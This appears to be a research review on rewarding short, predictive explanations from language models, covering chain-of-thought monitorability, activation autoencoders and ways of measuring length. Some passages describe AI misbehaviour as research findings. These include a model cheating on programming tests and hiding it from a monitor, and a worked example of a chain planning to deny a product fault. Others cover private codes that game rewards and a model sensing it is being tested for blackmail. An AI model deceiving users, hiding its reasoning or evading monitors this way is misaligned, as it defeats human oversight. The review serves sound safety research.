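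New readers were right 63.8% of the time with the resulting hints and 50.2% of the time with no hints. In a comparison run, the simulated reader learned from the decisions of a language model standing in for human readers. With hints from that run, people were right only 55.2% of the time. The language model was a poor substitute because it needed less help. With the original, untrained hints, it was right about 76.4% of the posts, while people were right about 51.3%. Shu and colleagues suspect that it could already recognise AI writing. A simulated reader trained on such a model's decisions gives hints credit for knowledge that people don't have.

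The result is good evidence that the decoder should resemble the eventual reader, but weaker evidence that readers understood more. After training, 81.4% of the hints for AI-written posts pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% under the other methods, so some readers may simply have inferred the model's verdict from its choice of hints. The experiment did not test whether they could judge new posts better on their own.

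The penalty on length was also very small. With natural logarithms, adding 100 tokens lowers the reward by about as much as raising a reader's chance of being right from 50% to 55% increases it. For a code that uses 16.6 bits per token, this penalty corresponds to a λ of about 1/11,500.

### Data about the world

Whether an AI wrote a post is a fact about the world outside the model that explains it. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also used a target outside the model, the choices people make between gambles. In one problem, option A is $27 for certain, and option B is a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. About 71% of people chose B. The aim was a model that could predict and explain such percentages, so that psychologists could read its reasoning as a theory of how people choose.

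The model, Qwen-2.5-7B, was trained on 13,102 problems. It made 12 attempts at each one, writing out its reasoning and then a prediction. The reward was 1 minus the gap between the predicted and actual share of people choosing B, so a prediction of 60% in the example would receive a reward of 0.89. Correct formatting added a small bonus. The reward did not penalize length, but there was a limit of 1,024 tokens. The reasoning grew longer during the first pass through the data, then settled between 500 and 650 tokens.

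On 1,462 new problems, the trained model's typical error was about 12 percentage points, compared with 26 for the original model. (These are square roots of the mean squared errors, 0.0148 and 0.0694.) Two other versions of the model, trained to give the percentages directly without reasoning, were about as accurate, so the reasoning neither improved nor reduced accuracy overall.

The researchers then tested whether the improvement came from the text of the reasoning. They removed the final predictions from the trained model's reasoning and asked the original model to finish it. The original model's typical error fell from 26 points to 15, compared with 12 for the trained model. When the trained model instead finished the original model's reasoning, its error rose to 26. So the trained model did rely on the written reasoning, and the original model could use it without the training. Part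 of this effect may be copying, because the reasoning often led to a prediction, and deleting the formatted answer at the end would not remove an estimate stated earlier.

The reasoning mostly contained conventional ideas. The two most common themes were calculating the average payoff of each option and people's dislike of risk, each accounting for about 29% to 36% of the steps. Twenty people, mainly researchers and graduate students, compared reasoning from the trained and original models without seeing the predictions. They found the trained model's reasoning more reasonable 61.5% of the time, a modest preference in a small sample.

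Zhu and colleagues also replaced the human data with artificial data for which they knew the right explanation. When the artificial choosers always took the option with the higher average payoff, the model's reasoning soon focused on average payoffs. When the percentages were random, the model predicted 50% every time and its reasoning became gibberish in several languages. There was no pattern to find, so coherent text scored no higher than gibberish. An empty explanation would have scored highest if the reward had included any penalty for length.

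In the third and most informative artificial data set, the choosers' only rule was to favour the option with fewer possible outcomes, whatever the amounts or probabilities. The model learned this rule almost perfectly, with its reward climbing to about 0.97 out of 1. Yet dislike of complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the mechanisms mentioned in its reasoning. The instructions still described the task as predicting human choices, which probably encouraged the model to keep mentioning the usual psychological causes. Evidently, a model can predict choices almost perfectly while its explanation covers other causes at greater length than the real one. A penalty on length would discourage the model from including those other causes.

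The model also wrote separate reasoning for every gamble, and the researchers had another language model, GPT-4.1, list the mechanisms in it to get an overall picture. A reward that counted the full length of every explanation would instead favour stating a theory of choice once and applying it to all the problems. The method may also be unable to produce new theories. The researchers think that training mostly brings out ideas the model already has, so a model trained before the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised prospect theory would probably not have discovered it. A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, failed to compare average payoffs at all, and its predictions were much worse with reasoning than without.

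Even a correct theory of how people gamble would explain people's behavior, not the model's reasoning. The model would earn the same reward if it reached its prediction some other way and wrote down a theory that happened to agree. The swap makes this less likely for the text as a whole, because changing the text changed the prediction, but it doesn't show which of the stated reasons had any effect.

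### The model's own output

Someone overseeing a model usually wants to know about the model. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, therefore made the model's own output the target. They rewarded *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, here between the chain of thought and the output. The model writes several samples for the same prompt X, each with a chain of thought E and an output O. The reward for sample i is

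[log2 p(Oi | X, Ei) − log2 (average of p(Oi | X, Ek) over all samples k)] / (number of tokens in Oi).

The first term is how likely the output is after its own chain of thought. The second is how likely the same output is after a chain picked at random from the samples, which stands in for its likelihood given the prompt alone. The model computes all these probabilities, so it also serves as the decoder.

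Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI system whether a blender has a known fault, and the system can reply only "Yes" or "No", each a single token. The blender does have a fault. The system writes four samples.

| Chain of thought | Reply | Chance of "Yes" after this chain | Chance of "No" after this chain | Reward in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The lid leaks, so I'll tell them." | Yes | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.24 |
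| "The lid leaks, but I'll deny it." | No | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| "I should be polite." | No | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| "I should be brief." | No | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

The average chance of "Yes" across the four chains is 0.38, so the first sample earns log2(0.90/0.38), or 1.24 bits. The average chance of "No" is 0.62, so the second earns log2(0.98/0.62), or 0.66 bits. The vague chains earn little because the reply is nearly as likely without them. Openly planning to lie earns more than being vague, and the reward has no term for honesty. The first chain scores highest only because its reply was less predictable.

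The example also shows a gap in the method. If all four chains had stated a plan to deny the fault, and each had led to "No" with probability 0.98, every reward would have been zero. When a model always lies, the method doesn't reward it for stating its plan to lie, because its reply is already predictable from the prompt.

Anwar and colleagues added a cap on the rewards for each prompt, set at the 75th percentile, so that the model would improve its least informative chains of thought instead of perfecting its best ones. They also limited how much training could change the answer that a given chain of thought leads to. Without this limit, the model could earn the reward by turning old phrases into a private code, for example by using "I should be polite" to signal "No" and "I should be brief" to signal "Yes".

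The limit applies to the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the outputs after a given chain differ from those of the original model. To calculate it, one squares each new probability, divides by the old one, adds up the results and subtracts 1. If "I should be polite" came to mean "No" every time, the divergence would be 1/0.7 − 1, or 0.43. If it came to mean "Yes" every time, the divergence would be 1/0.3 − 1, or 2.33. The compression experiment below used a limit of either 0.5 or 1, so the divergence from sharpening this phrase's usual meaning would be below both limits, and the divergence from reversing it would be above both.

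The limit applies to what follows each chain, so the model can still write different chains. It can improve in two ways, and the reward doesn't favour either. In *revelation*, the model behaves as before but its reasoning now discloses what it is doing, as if the third sample had become a copy of the second. In *replacement*, the model switches to a different chain and a different output, as if the third sample had become a copy of the first.

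### Restoring what compression removed

The researchers ran their main test of the method for short, informative explanations on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They first trained it to reason briefly on difficult science questions, using a length penalty that applied only when all its attempts at a question were correct. After 200 steps, its median chain of thought shrank from 681 tokens to 230. A language model graded the chains for legibility and coverage from 0 to 4, and the combined monitorability score fell from 3.794 to 3.480. The researchers then trained this model with the mutual-information reward. The table gives the results with a budget of 1.

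| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy: original, compressed, after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 56.3% | 80.2% | 50.4%, 44.3%, 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 42.4% | 82.2% | 78.6%, 75.5%, 76.7% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% | 77.9%, 58.8%, 64.2% |

On the science questions, the model recovered more than half of the monitorability it had lost and gave up only a fifth of the savings from compression. Three language models used as judges all scored the chains higher than before, by 0.18 to 0.19 points. The results were weaker on the mathematics problems, where the model recovered less than a quarter of the lost monitorability and remained almost 14 percentage points less accurate than before compression.

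On the science questions, training on mutual information without the limit reduced accuracy to 27.4% and lowered the monitorability score. The average chain of thought grew to 1,931 tokens, compared with 515 with the limit. On this evidence, the limit is essential to the method.

In the compression experiment, Anwar and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for every token of reasoning, and this was competitive, so much of the recovery may come from letting the model write more. Another experiment gives better evidence that information matters separately from length. It used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it in its reasoning. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating at first and 37.4% after the mutual-information training, but only 3.9% after a length reward that produced chains of about the same length. The model also cheated much less often, mostly through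 replacement.

The mutual-information reward itself does not penalize long explanations, since it divides by the length of the output rather than the length of the explanation. The compression experiment applied the two parts of a description-length reward in sequence, first brevity and then prediction. Nobody has yet shown what happens when a model has to balance the two throughout.

An MMLU-Pro example shows what the recovered text looks like and why it is hard to interpret. The task was to pick the true statement about neural networks from a list of ten. The compressed model wrote that many were false, identified the true one and answered. The retrained model chose the same answer, but first went through the other options and gave a short reason for rejecting most of them. A person can check the second chain much more easily, but the example doesn't show whether the model needed those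 rejections to reach its answer.

An explanation may predict an output and still name the wrong causes. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RewardExplainer* on reward models, which score other models' responses during training. Their explainer compared two responses and named features that might explain why one scored higher. To check a feature, they added it to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. After training on these checks, one version of the explainer predicted which response was preferred with 92% accuracy, but only 48% of the features it named passed both checks. Rewriting a response can introduce other changes, so some real causes may have failed the checks. The gap is still large enough to suggest that accurate prediction is a weak guide to whether a stated cause is real.

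Anwar and colleagues say they address only the first of three problems. A chain of thought may lack the information a monitor needs, contain it in a form people cannot follow, or state it plainly to a monitor that still gets the answer wrong. The limit on changed meanings should help with readability, because it ties each chain to the original model's use of words, but computing the reward does not involve a human reader.

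### The model's internal state

A chain of thought covers only what the model writes down. While processing text, a language model also computes intermediate results, which are long lists of numbers called *activations*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system at Anthropic to explain these activations in words. Each explanation must predict the activation it describes.

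The system has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation and describes it in English. The *reconstructor*, which is the decoder, reads the description without seeing the activation or the original text, and produces a list of numbers. The closer these numbers are to the original activation, measured by squared error, the higher the verbalizer's reward. Using squared error is equivalent to using log p(T | E) if the decoder's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

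In each round of training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes the more successful ones more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to turn the descriptions into activations, so the two parts adapt to each other.

This loop did not work from scratch, because the verbalizer had never received an activation as input and wrote nonsense. So the researchers first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read passages of text and guess what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. They trained both parts on these guesses, which accounted for about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%. A penalty for drifting from the starting point helped keep the text readable.

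The reward doesn't penalize length here either, but descriptions are capped at just under 500 tokens. A cap can still discourage padding, since useless words take up room that useful ones could fill.

### What the descriptions have revealed

The descriptions have helped researchers find out why models misbehave. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in their original languages.

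In another case, a safety test gave the same model a chance to blackmail an engineer. The model's written reasoning didn't mention a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Because nobody can directly check what the model believed, the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, which should make a model less likely to suspect a test. They sampled 50 descriptions from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

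They also edited some descriptions and used the reconstructor to convert the edits into changes to the model's activations. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse and made related changes. When the change to the activations was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, but it shows that the descriptions can contain something the model uses.

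### Invented details and hidden encoding

Many of the specific claims in the descriptions are false. For example, a description of a passage about a Korean dynasty's records might name a source the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more reliable if it recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

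Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could also develop a hidden code. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. If the information were in the exact wording or order, the reconstructor should have failed. Its accuracy dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is reasonable evidence against a code that depends on particular words, but weaker evidence against one that depends on the choice of topics, because a false claim about a dynasty is still in the description after translation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds an independent reconstructor as another safeguard, which scores the descriptions alongside the one trained with the verbalizer.

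Writing quality fell steadily during training, although the rate of false claims stayed about the same. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), however, found that in three families of open models, unsupported details and writing faults both increased during training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. An alternative reward reduced both increases while keeping the gain in usefulness. It scores a description by the whole range of activations that would fit it, whereas the standard method uses a single best guess.

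Researchers later tested how much the truth of the descriptions depends on the initial guesses by training two autoencoders on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started with ordinary guesses, and the other with statements that Claude had tried to make false. After reinforcement learning, the first accounted for 70% of the variation in the activations and the second for 68%. But when a language model checked their claims against the original passages, it rated 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims as true and 0.7% of the second's. Training had lowered the first autoencoder's rate from 21%.

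| Starting descriptions | Variation accounted for at the end | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, and that word carries much of the information the reconstructor needs. An autoencoder that started from descriptions of only the end of the passage reached 67%. The false claims may also have varied with the passage in ways the reconstructor could learn.

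Reinforcement learning removed useless text. When every starting description ended with the same sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It used up part of a 150-token limit and, being the same every time, conveyed nothing about the activation. A false statement that differs between activations can be informative, and then the reward doesn't favor removing it.

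These experiments used one small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's comparable setup. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more truthful, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details correct, even though it accounted for only 61% of the variation. Reconstruction scores are therefore a poor way to compare how truthful two autoencoders are.

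*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this weakness comes from the target itself. A text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a nickname can identify a person without describing them. Slava Chalnev independently developed a version whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Chalnev took this as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good. Picking out one item in 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, so most of a description could be wrong without affecting the result.

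Even an accurate description would cover only one activation, at one layer of the network and one position in the text, so it could hardly be reused. It would not explain how the model computed that activation or later used it. Describing every position in a long text is impractical because each description is about 500 tokens long.

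## Choosing the language in which length is counted

The length of an explanation, L(E), depends on the code the trainer chooses. Feldman's hardest category has a formula of length 10 in one language, but adding a single connective to that language reduces the length to 3. The choice matters even more in a training reward, because the model will drift towards whatever wording is short in the chosen code.

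### The invariance theorem

For programming languages there is a limit to how much the choice can matter. Let K_Python(x) be the length in bits of the shortest Python program that prints the text x. In another general-purpose language, such as LISP, someone can write an interpreter that runs Python programs. The interpreter followed by the shortest Python program is then a LISP program that prints x, so K_LISP(x) is at most K_Python(x) + c, where c is the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. If c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters,

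|K_Python(x) − K_LISP(x)| ≤ c for every text x.

This is the *invariance theorem*, and it matters because c does not depend on x. Andrei Kolmogorov, one of its three independent discoverers, estimated that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits (quoted in Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004, *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*). He concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* is, for practical purposes, a single number.

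A constant of 300 bits is 0.01% of the length of a 3-million-bit description. But if one explanation takes 28 bits and another takes 40, the constant is 25 times the difference between them, so under the theorem, either one could be shorter in some other reasonable language.

An unreasonable language can favour any text. Given an existing language, we can define a new one in which the program "1" prints a chosen explanation and every other program is an old program with a 0 in front. The chosen explanation now takes 1 bit, and everything else takes at most one bit more than before. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a construction of this kind, and *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the dependence on language a "fundamental problem" for short sequences. The problem persists in recent work on neural networks. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*,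 Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed description-length measures for the type of network behind current language models. They proved that, as the network's resources grow, no other code can give descriptions that are shorter by more than a constant, but they acknowledge that this constant becomes negligible only as the data become more complex.

The theorem also applies only to the shortest programs. A reward has to measure the length of the explanation a model wrote, and that length can differ by any amount between two codes.

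### Counting tokens

The simplest code gives every token the same length, so the trainer only has to count tokens. The count depends on how the vocabulary divides text into tokens. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) added 250 tokens, each standing for a frequent phrase such as "The answer is", to the vocabularies of three reasoning models. After some training with them, the models' chains of thought were 8.1% shorter on average across five mathematics benchmarks, and 17% shorter for one model on competition problems. The same training without the new tokens left the length almost unchanged. A reader still sees whole phrases, because each new token appears as the words it stands for.

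This saves computing time, since the model performs one step per token, but it does not mean there is less to read. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff give the usual correction for comparing alphabets of different sizes, which is to multiply the number of symbols by the logarithm of the alphabet's size. Here the correction makes almost no difference, because increasing a vocabulary from 151,669 to 151,919 tokens raises the length of each token by about 0.01%, while the number of tokens falls by several per cent.

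### Counting surprisal

The *surprisal* of a token is −log2 of the probability that a language model, here called the *scoring model*, assigns to it given the preceding text. The sum of the surprisals is the length of the whole text, in bits, in a code based on that model.

Suppose an AI system has to justify a step in a problem about two whole numbers, and it can write either a plain sentence or a shorthand version. Suppose also that the language model used to measure length typically gives each token of the sentence a probability of 1/4, which counts as 2 bits, and each token of the shorthand a probability of 1/256, which counts as 8 bits.

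| Explanation | Tokens | Bits if every token takes 16.6 | Bits of surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sum is odd, so one of the numbers must be even." | 14 | 232 | 28 |
| "odd sum ∴ one even" | 5 | 83 | 40 |

If the shorthand and the sentence help the decoder equally, only their length affects the reward. Counting tokens favours the shorthand, but counting surprisal favours the sentence because the shorthand leaves out predictable words, which add little to the total, and keeps the ones that are hard to guess.

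Real reasoning text can be more predictable than this. Zhao and colleagues measured the average uncertainty about the next token, using the model that had written the text. It was 1.27 bits outside the stock phrases and 79% lower within the longest phrases, after the first token. Merging such a phrase into one token therefore removes many tokens from the count but very few bits.

Shorthand would take fewer total bits than the sentence in the table if it averaged less than 5.6 bits per token, as a familiar abbreviation such as "QED" might. If the model used to measure length was trained on a lot of mathematics, it will assign few bits to mathematicians' abbreviations, whether or not the eventual reader is a mathematician.

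### Length in a formal grammar

A formal grammar specifies the permitted symbols and how they may combine, so a program can measure an explanation without a language model. Suppose the grammar has 13 symbols: →, or, not, ∃ ("there is"), =, +, ×, 2, a, b, k, odd and even. With each operator written before the things it applies to, the same step becomes

→ odd + a b or even a even b

which is 10 symbols at log2 13, or 3.7 bits, each, for a total of 37 bits. Without "odd" and "even", the grammar has 11 symbols and the formula has to spell out both ideas. "a is even" becomes "there is a k such that a = 2 × k", and the whole step needs 26 symbols and 90 bits. The step is no harder for anyone who knows what an even number is. The extra 53 bits come entirely from the designer's choice of symbols.

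A grammar is useful to a trainer because each formula has an exact meaning that a program can check, and its length does not depend on a language model's training data. But someone must translate a chain of thought from ordinary English into the grammar before counting its length.

In any grammar, a statement's length depends on how it is written, not on what it claims. "All things are blue crabs" is short, yet it rules out almost everything. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) uses this example to argue for choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the evidence, meaning the one compatible with the most possibilities. In one test, a program saw 14 of the 16 entries in a small table of binary addition and had to infer a rule. The weakest rule reproduced the full table in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. With only 6 entries, the rates were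 11% and 10%. Bennett's proof that weakness is the best criterion assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which real tasks are not. Weakness also has no bearing on whether a person can read the rule, so it could replace length as a guide to truth but not to understandability.

### Why the pricing model must stay frozen

Surprisal is a stable measure only if the model that computes it does not learn from the texts it measures. Suppose the trainer kept updating that model on the AI system's output. As the shorthand in the table became common, the model would assign it a higher probability. At a probability of 1/2 per token, the shorthand would take 5 bits instead of 40. Since probabilities add up to 1, ordinary wording would take more bits. The AI system and the measuring model could converge on a private code, and the falling bit count would look like progress.

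Letting the AI system measure the length of its own writing is even worse, because it can make any text count as almost zero length by becoming certain to write it. Freezing the model that measures length enforces the rule that sender and receiver must agree on the code before seeing the data.

Even with a frozen model, the length assigned to an expression can change within a single text, because the model predicts each token from the ones before. A strange abbreviation adds a lot of length the first time and usually less with each repetition. A long chain of thought can therefore still introduce its own notation, although the early uses count in full.

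### Training a model on surprisal

Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, trained models at Qualcomm AI Research with a reward of this kind. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. They then subtracted β times the total surprisal of the chain of thought, as measured by a frozen base model, Qwen2.5. (A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions.) At the milder of their two main settings, β was 0.00005 per natural unit of surprisal, so a chain of about 2,900 bits lost a tenth of a point. That is small compared with the point for a correct answer, but when all 16 attempts at a question are correct, only the penalty makes their rewards differ.

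The reward is derived from the *conditional information bottleneck*. An information bottleneck keeps as little information about an input as possible while still predicting a target. "Conditional" means that the chain of thought gets credit only for what it adds to the question, because the model answering still has the question as input. The model used to measure length is not given the question. An unusual name or number copied from the question therefore adds as much length as a new one, which discourages repeating the question.

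Massoli and colleagues also showed that a penalty for missing a target length corresponds to a code in which texts of that length have the shortest encodings. The encodings grow steadily longer as texts get shorter or longer than the target. Like the uniform code implied by a fixed penalty per token, this code ignores which words a text contains.

To test whether the words matter, they trained two small reasoning models with a uniform penalty per token. They tuned the penalty and picked the versions whose reasoning was closest in length to that of the models trained on surprisal. The table shows averages over five math and science benchmarks.

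| Model | Penalty | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | none (original model) | 48.1% | 6,959 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | per token | 46.0% | 5,224 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | surprisal | 49.9% | 5,113 |
| DLER-1.5B | none (original model) | 47.7% | 2,937 |
| DLER-1.5B | per token | 47.0% | 2,813 |
| DLER-1.5B | surprisal | 48.6% | 2,789 |

The surprisal penalty gave higher average accuracy than the other penalty in both models, at almost the same length. The gains over the original models may come partly from the additional training on mathematics, so the comparison between the two penalties is more informative. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but the surprisal penalty did better on all five for both models.

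The penalties also produced different text. Massoli and colleagues counted phrases such as "Wait", "Let me check" and "Alternatively", which often introduce second thoughts. For DeepScaleR, the most accurate version trained on a per-token penalty used 12.2 of these phrases per 1,000 tokens, while the version trained on the surprisal penalty used 7.5. For DLER, the rates were 10.6 and 5.3.

The quality of the model that measures surprisal also matters. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, DeepScaleR's reasoning chains on the mathematics benchmarks shrank to half their original length, with accuracy almost unchanged at 44.7% against 44.8%. Massoli and colleagues warn that a very weak model would spread its probabilities so evenly that surprisal would become a token count again. A model from a different family might split text into different tokens and penalise formatting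 instead of wordiness. The extra computation slowed the generation of training text by less than 7%, even with the 7-billion-parameter model.

Their sample outputs are in full English sentences. One problem is to find the sum of the digits of a two-digit number whose cube is 912,673. The original model used 965 tokens, trying 99 and 98 before it reached 97 and then checking the result again. The retrained model used 210 tokens and wrote that the cube root is approximately 97, "since 97³ = 912,673". A person can easily read this and verify the multiplication, but it doesn't explain how the model found 97. Counting length by surprisal kept the wording legible here but reduced how much of the reasoning was covered.

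*InfoDensity* (2026), a related method, rewards chains of thought in which the model's uncertainty falls quickly and ends low, and has a separate term for length. The uncertainty term tracks the model's progress towards an answer but does not measure how familiar the wording is.

### The objection from redundancy

A more basic problem with rewarding short descriptions is that the shortest ones may be hard to read. In information theory, an optimal code removes everything predictable from a message, but people rely on predictable material when they read.

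Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. Recording the winner as a binary number takes 3 bits per race. Giving the favourites shorter codewords (0 for the first horse, 10 for the second, 110 for the third and so on) reduces the average to 2 bits, and no code can do better. Wins by the first, second and third horses, in that order, become 010110. If noise flips the first bit, the message becomes 110110, or two wins by the third horse. The receiver gets the wrong winners and the wrong number of races, with no sign of an error. In ordinary English, someone who reads "fisrt, second, third" can see both the mistake and what the writer meant.

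An optimally compressed message looks random, because any pattern left in it would allow further compression. The shortest possible explanation would therefore be unreadable.

Measuring length by surprisal avoids the literal version of this problem because the reader receives the English text, not the codeword whose length is counted. Predictable words add few bits to the codeword, so there is no incentive to cut them from a sentence the model needs, and keeping them may save bits. This is why the 14-token sentence has a shorter codeword than the shorthand.

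The protection is weaker for whole sentences that repeat or check earlier ones. They may add few bits, but the model loses no reward by omitting them if the answer stays correct. Massoli and colleagues found this effect in their own models. The most predictable stretches of the reasoning chains had a surprisal of about 0.14 bits per token before training and about 0.29 after. Training had removed much of the predictable filler and packed more information into each token. They measured accuracy and length but did not test human readers, so their results don't show whether people would have missed the deleted material.

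Whether such material survives depends largely on the decoder. Suppose a reader misses a crucial step one time in five, and a 10-bit reminder would reduce this to one time in twenty. The reader's probability of the right answer rises from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the prediction loss by about 0.25 bits. The reminder therefore increases the reward if λ, the penalty per bit, is below about 1/40. An AI decoder that never misses the step would gain nothing from the reminder, so training would remove it. With a decoder that has human weaknesses, the reward can favor keeping the redundancy that people need.

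### Spreading information evenly

The total number of bits also leaves out how they are distributed. According to the *uniform information density* hypothesis in psycholinguistics, speakers spread information as evenly as they can, because a sudden burst of it overloads the listener. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, give the standard formula for the effort of processing an utterance of N words or tokens:

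effort ∝ (s1^k + s2^k + … + sN^k) + c × N

Here s1 to sN are the surprisals, c is a fixed effort per token, and k is greater than 1. Before the fixed effort is added, one token of 10 bits therefore takes more effort than ten tokens of 1 bit. With k = 2 and c = 1, chosen for illustration, the plain sentence in the earlier example takes 14 × 4 + 14 = 70 units of effort and the shorthand takes 5 × 64 + 5 = 325. The shorthand would be easier only if c were above about 29.

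Measuring length by surprisal agrees with this formula about the sentence and the shorthand, but not in general. Suppose another 14-token sentence has 13 tokens of 1 bit each and one of 15 bits. It also totals 28 bits and gets the same reward, but it needs 13 + 225 + 14 = 252 units of effort, more than three times as much. A trainer could penalise bursts of surprisal by raising each token's surprisal to a power before adding them up, although the result would no longer be a description length.

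Forcing evenness on a chain of thought might also harm the reasoning. Gwak and colleagues measured models' average uncertainty at each step of their solutions to mathematics problems. In good solutions, uncertainty tended to change smoothly from one step to the next but to be uneven overall. These solutions often started with exploration and settled down towards the end. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 40% accuracy on one competition. Picking the smoothest of five attempts at each problem raised this to 53%, while picking the most even attempt overall lowered it to 33%. The advantage of overall unevenness was less consistent in other models, and on another competition a Llama-based model did better with the even attempts. They attribute the difference from human speech to purpose, since a model reasons to solve a problem and a speaker talks to be understood. If so, evenness may be a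 better requirement for an explanation written for a reader than for the reasoning itself.

### Whether any language keeps everything readable

Even a well-chosen way of counting length cannot guarantee readable text if the subject has no readable description in the language. Ruthenis's plan is to compress data about the world into a description in a language like Python. One reader objected that this seemed to need a language that stays interpretable no matter what it describes. It is easy to think of languages that are more interpretable than a neural network, such as English, but much harder to imagine one in which every compressible thing is interpretable. Python may be more readable than C, but some Python programs are very hard to understand.

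The reader suggested that Ruthenis might be relying on the universe not to require such programs. Ruthenis agreed that the hope rested partly on this, so choosing a different language would not settle the dispute.

*Research Agenda* cites the invariance theorem as reassurance that translating the result into a readable language adds only a fixed length, that of an interpreter. But this also limits how strongly counting length in a readable language can discourage unreadable descriptions. Suppose the best readable Python description of some data takes 2 million bits. In an alien language the data take 1.9 million bits, and an interpreter for that language, written in Python, takes 10,000. The shortest Python description is then the interpreter followed by the alien text, at 1.91 million bits. Ruthenis expects any new language to be defined in small steps that people can follow. The conclusion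 that the result will be readable depends on this expectation, because switching to the alien language adds only 10,000 bits, however long the description gets.

The arithmetic is much more favourable for short explanations, because using 10,000 bits to define a language would save only a few bits on a 28-bit sentence.

### A cost that depends on the reader

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, include the reader in the measurement. Their subject is explanations of a neural network's internal workings. They divide the network into parts and look for the least complex explanation that still reproduces what each part does to within a set tolerance. Its complexity is the sum of two costs:

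total cost = representation cost + interpretation cost.

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect. It is the same for every reader, so a computer can minimise it. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to relate the parts to concepts the reader already has, and it grows as the parts get further from those concepts.

Reorganising a network into a more compact set of parts improves the explanation only if the representation cost falls by at least as much as the interpretation cost rises. Gauderis and colleagues call this the *parsimony criterion*. Whether a new division meets it can depend on the reader. Suppose the division shortens the description by 300 bits. The total cost falls by 200 bits for a specialist who needs 100 extra bits to make sense of the new parts, but rises by 200 for a newcomer who needs 500.

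They also point out that a trainer could ignore the effort of interpretation if the code always gave shorter descriptions to the parts that are easier to interpret, because any compression under that code would then satisfy the criterion. Codes that favour few connections or a clear hierarchy are attempts at this. Surprisal under a model of human text is a similar attempt for prose, which treats familiar wording as easy wording.

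The result is a theorem about codes that meet this condition, and the paper doesn't test whether any existing code does. Gauderis and colleagues also note that standard description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which makes it a poor model of people. For example, neither the length nor the surprisal of a line of code golf reflects how long it takes to work out.

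## How a growing vocabulary affects readability in program synthesis

An explanation can be shorter in a language that already has words for what it describes. Ruthenis's plan for a readable world-model relies on this by letting the compressor define new terms, as long as the definitions count toward the total length. Program synthesis, the automatic search for programs that do a given job, has long worked the same way, so its results show what kind of code and vocabulary such a search produces.

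### Short programs in a fixed language

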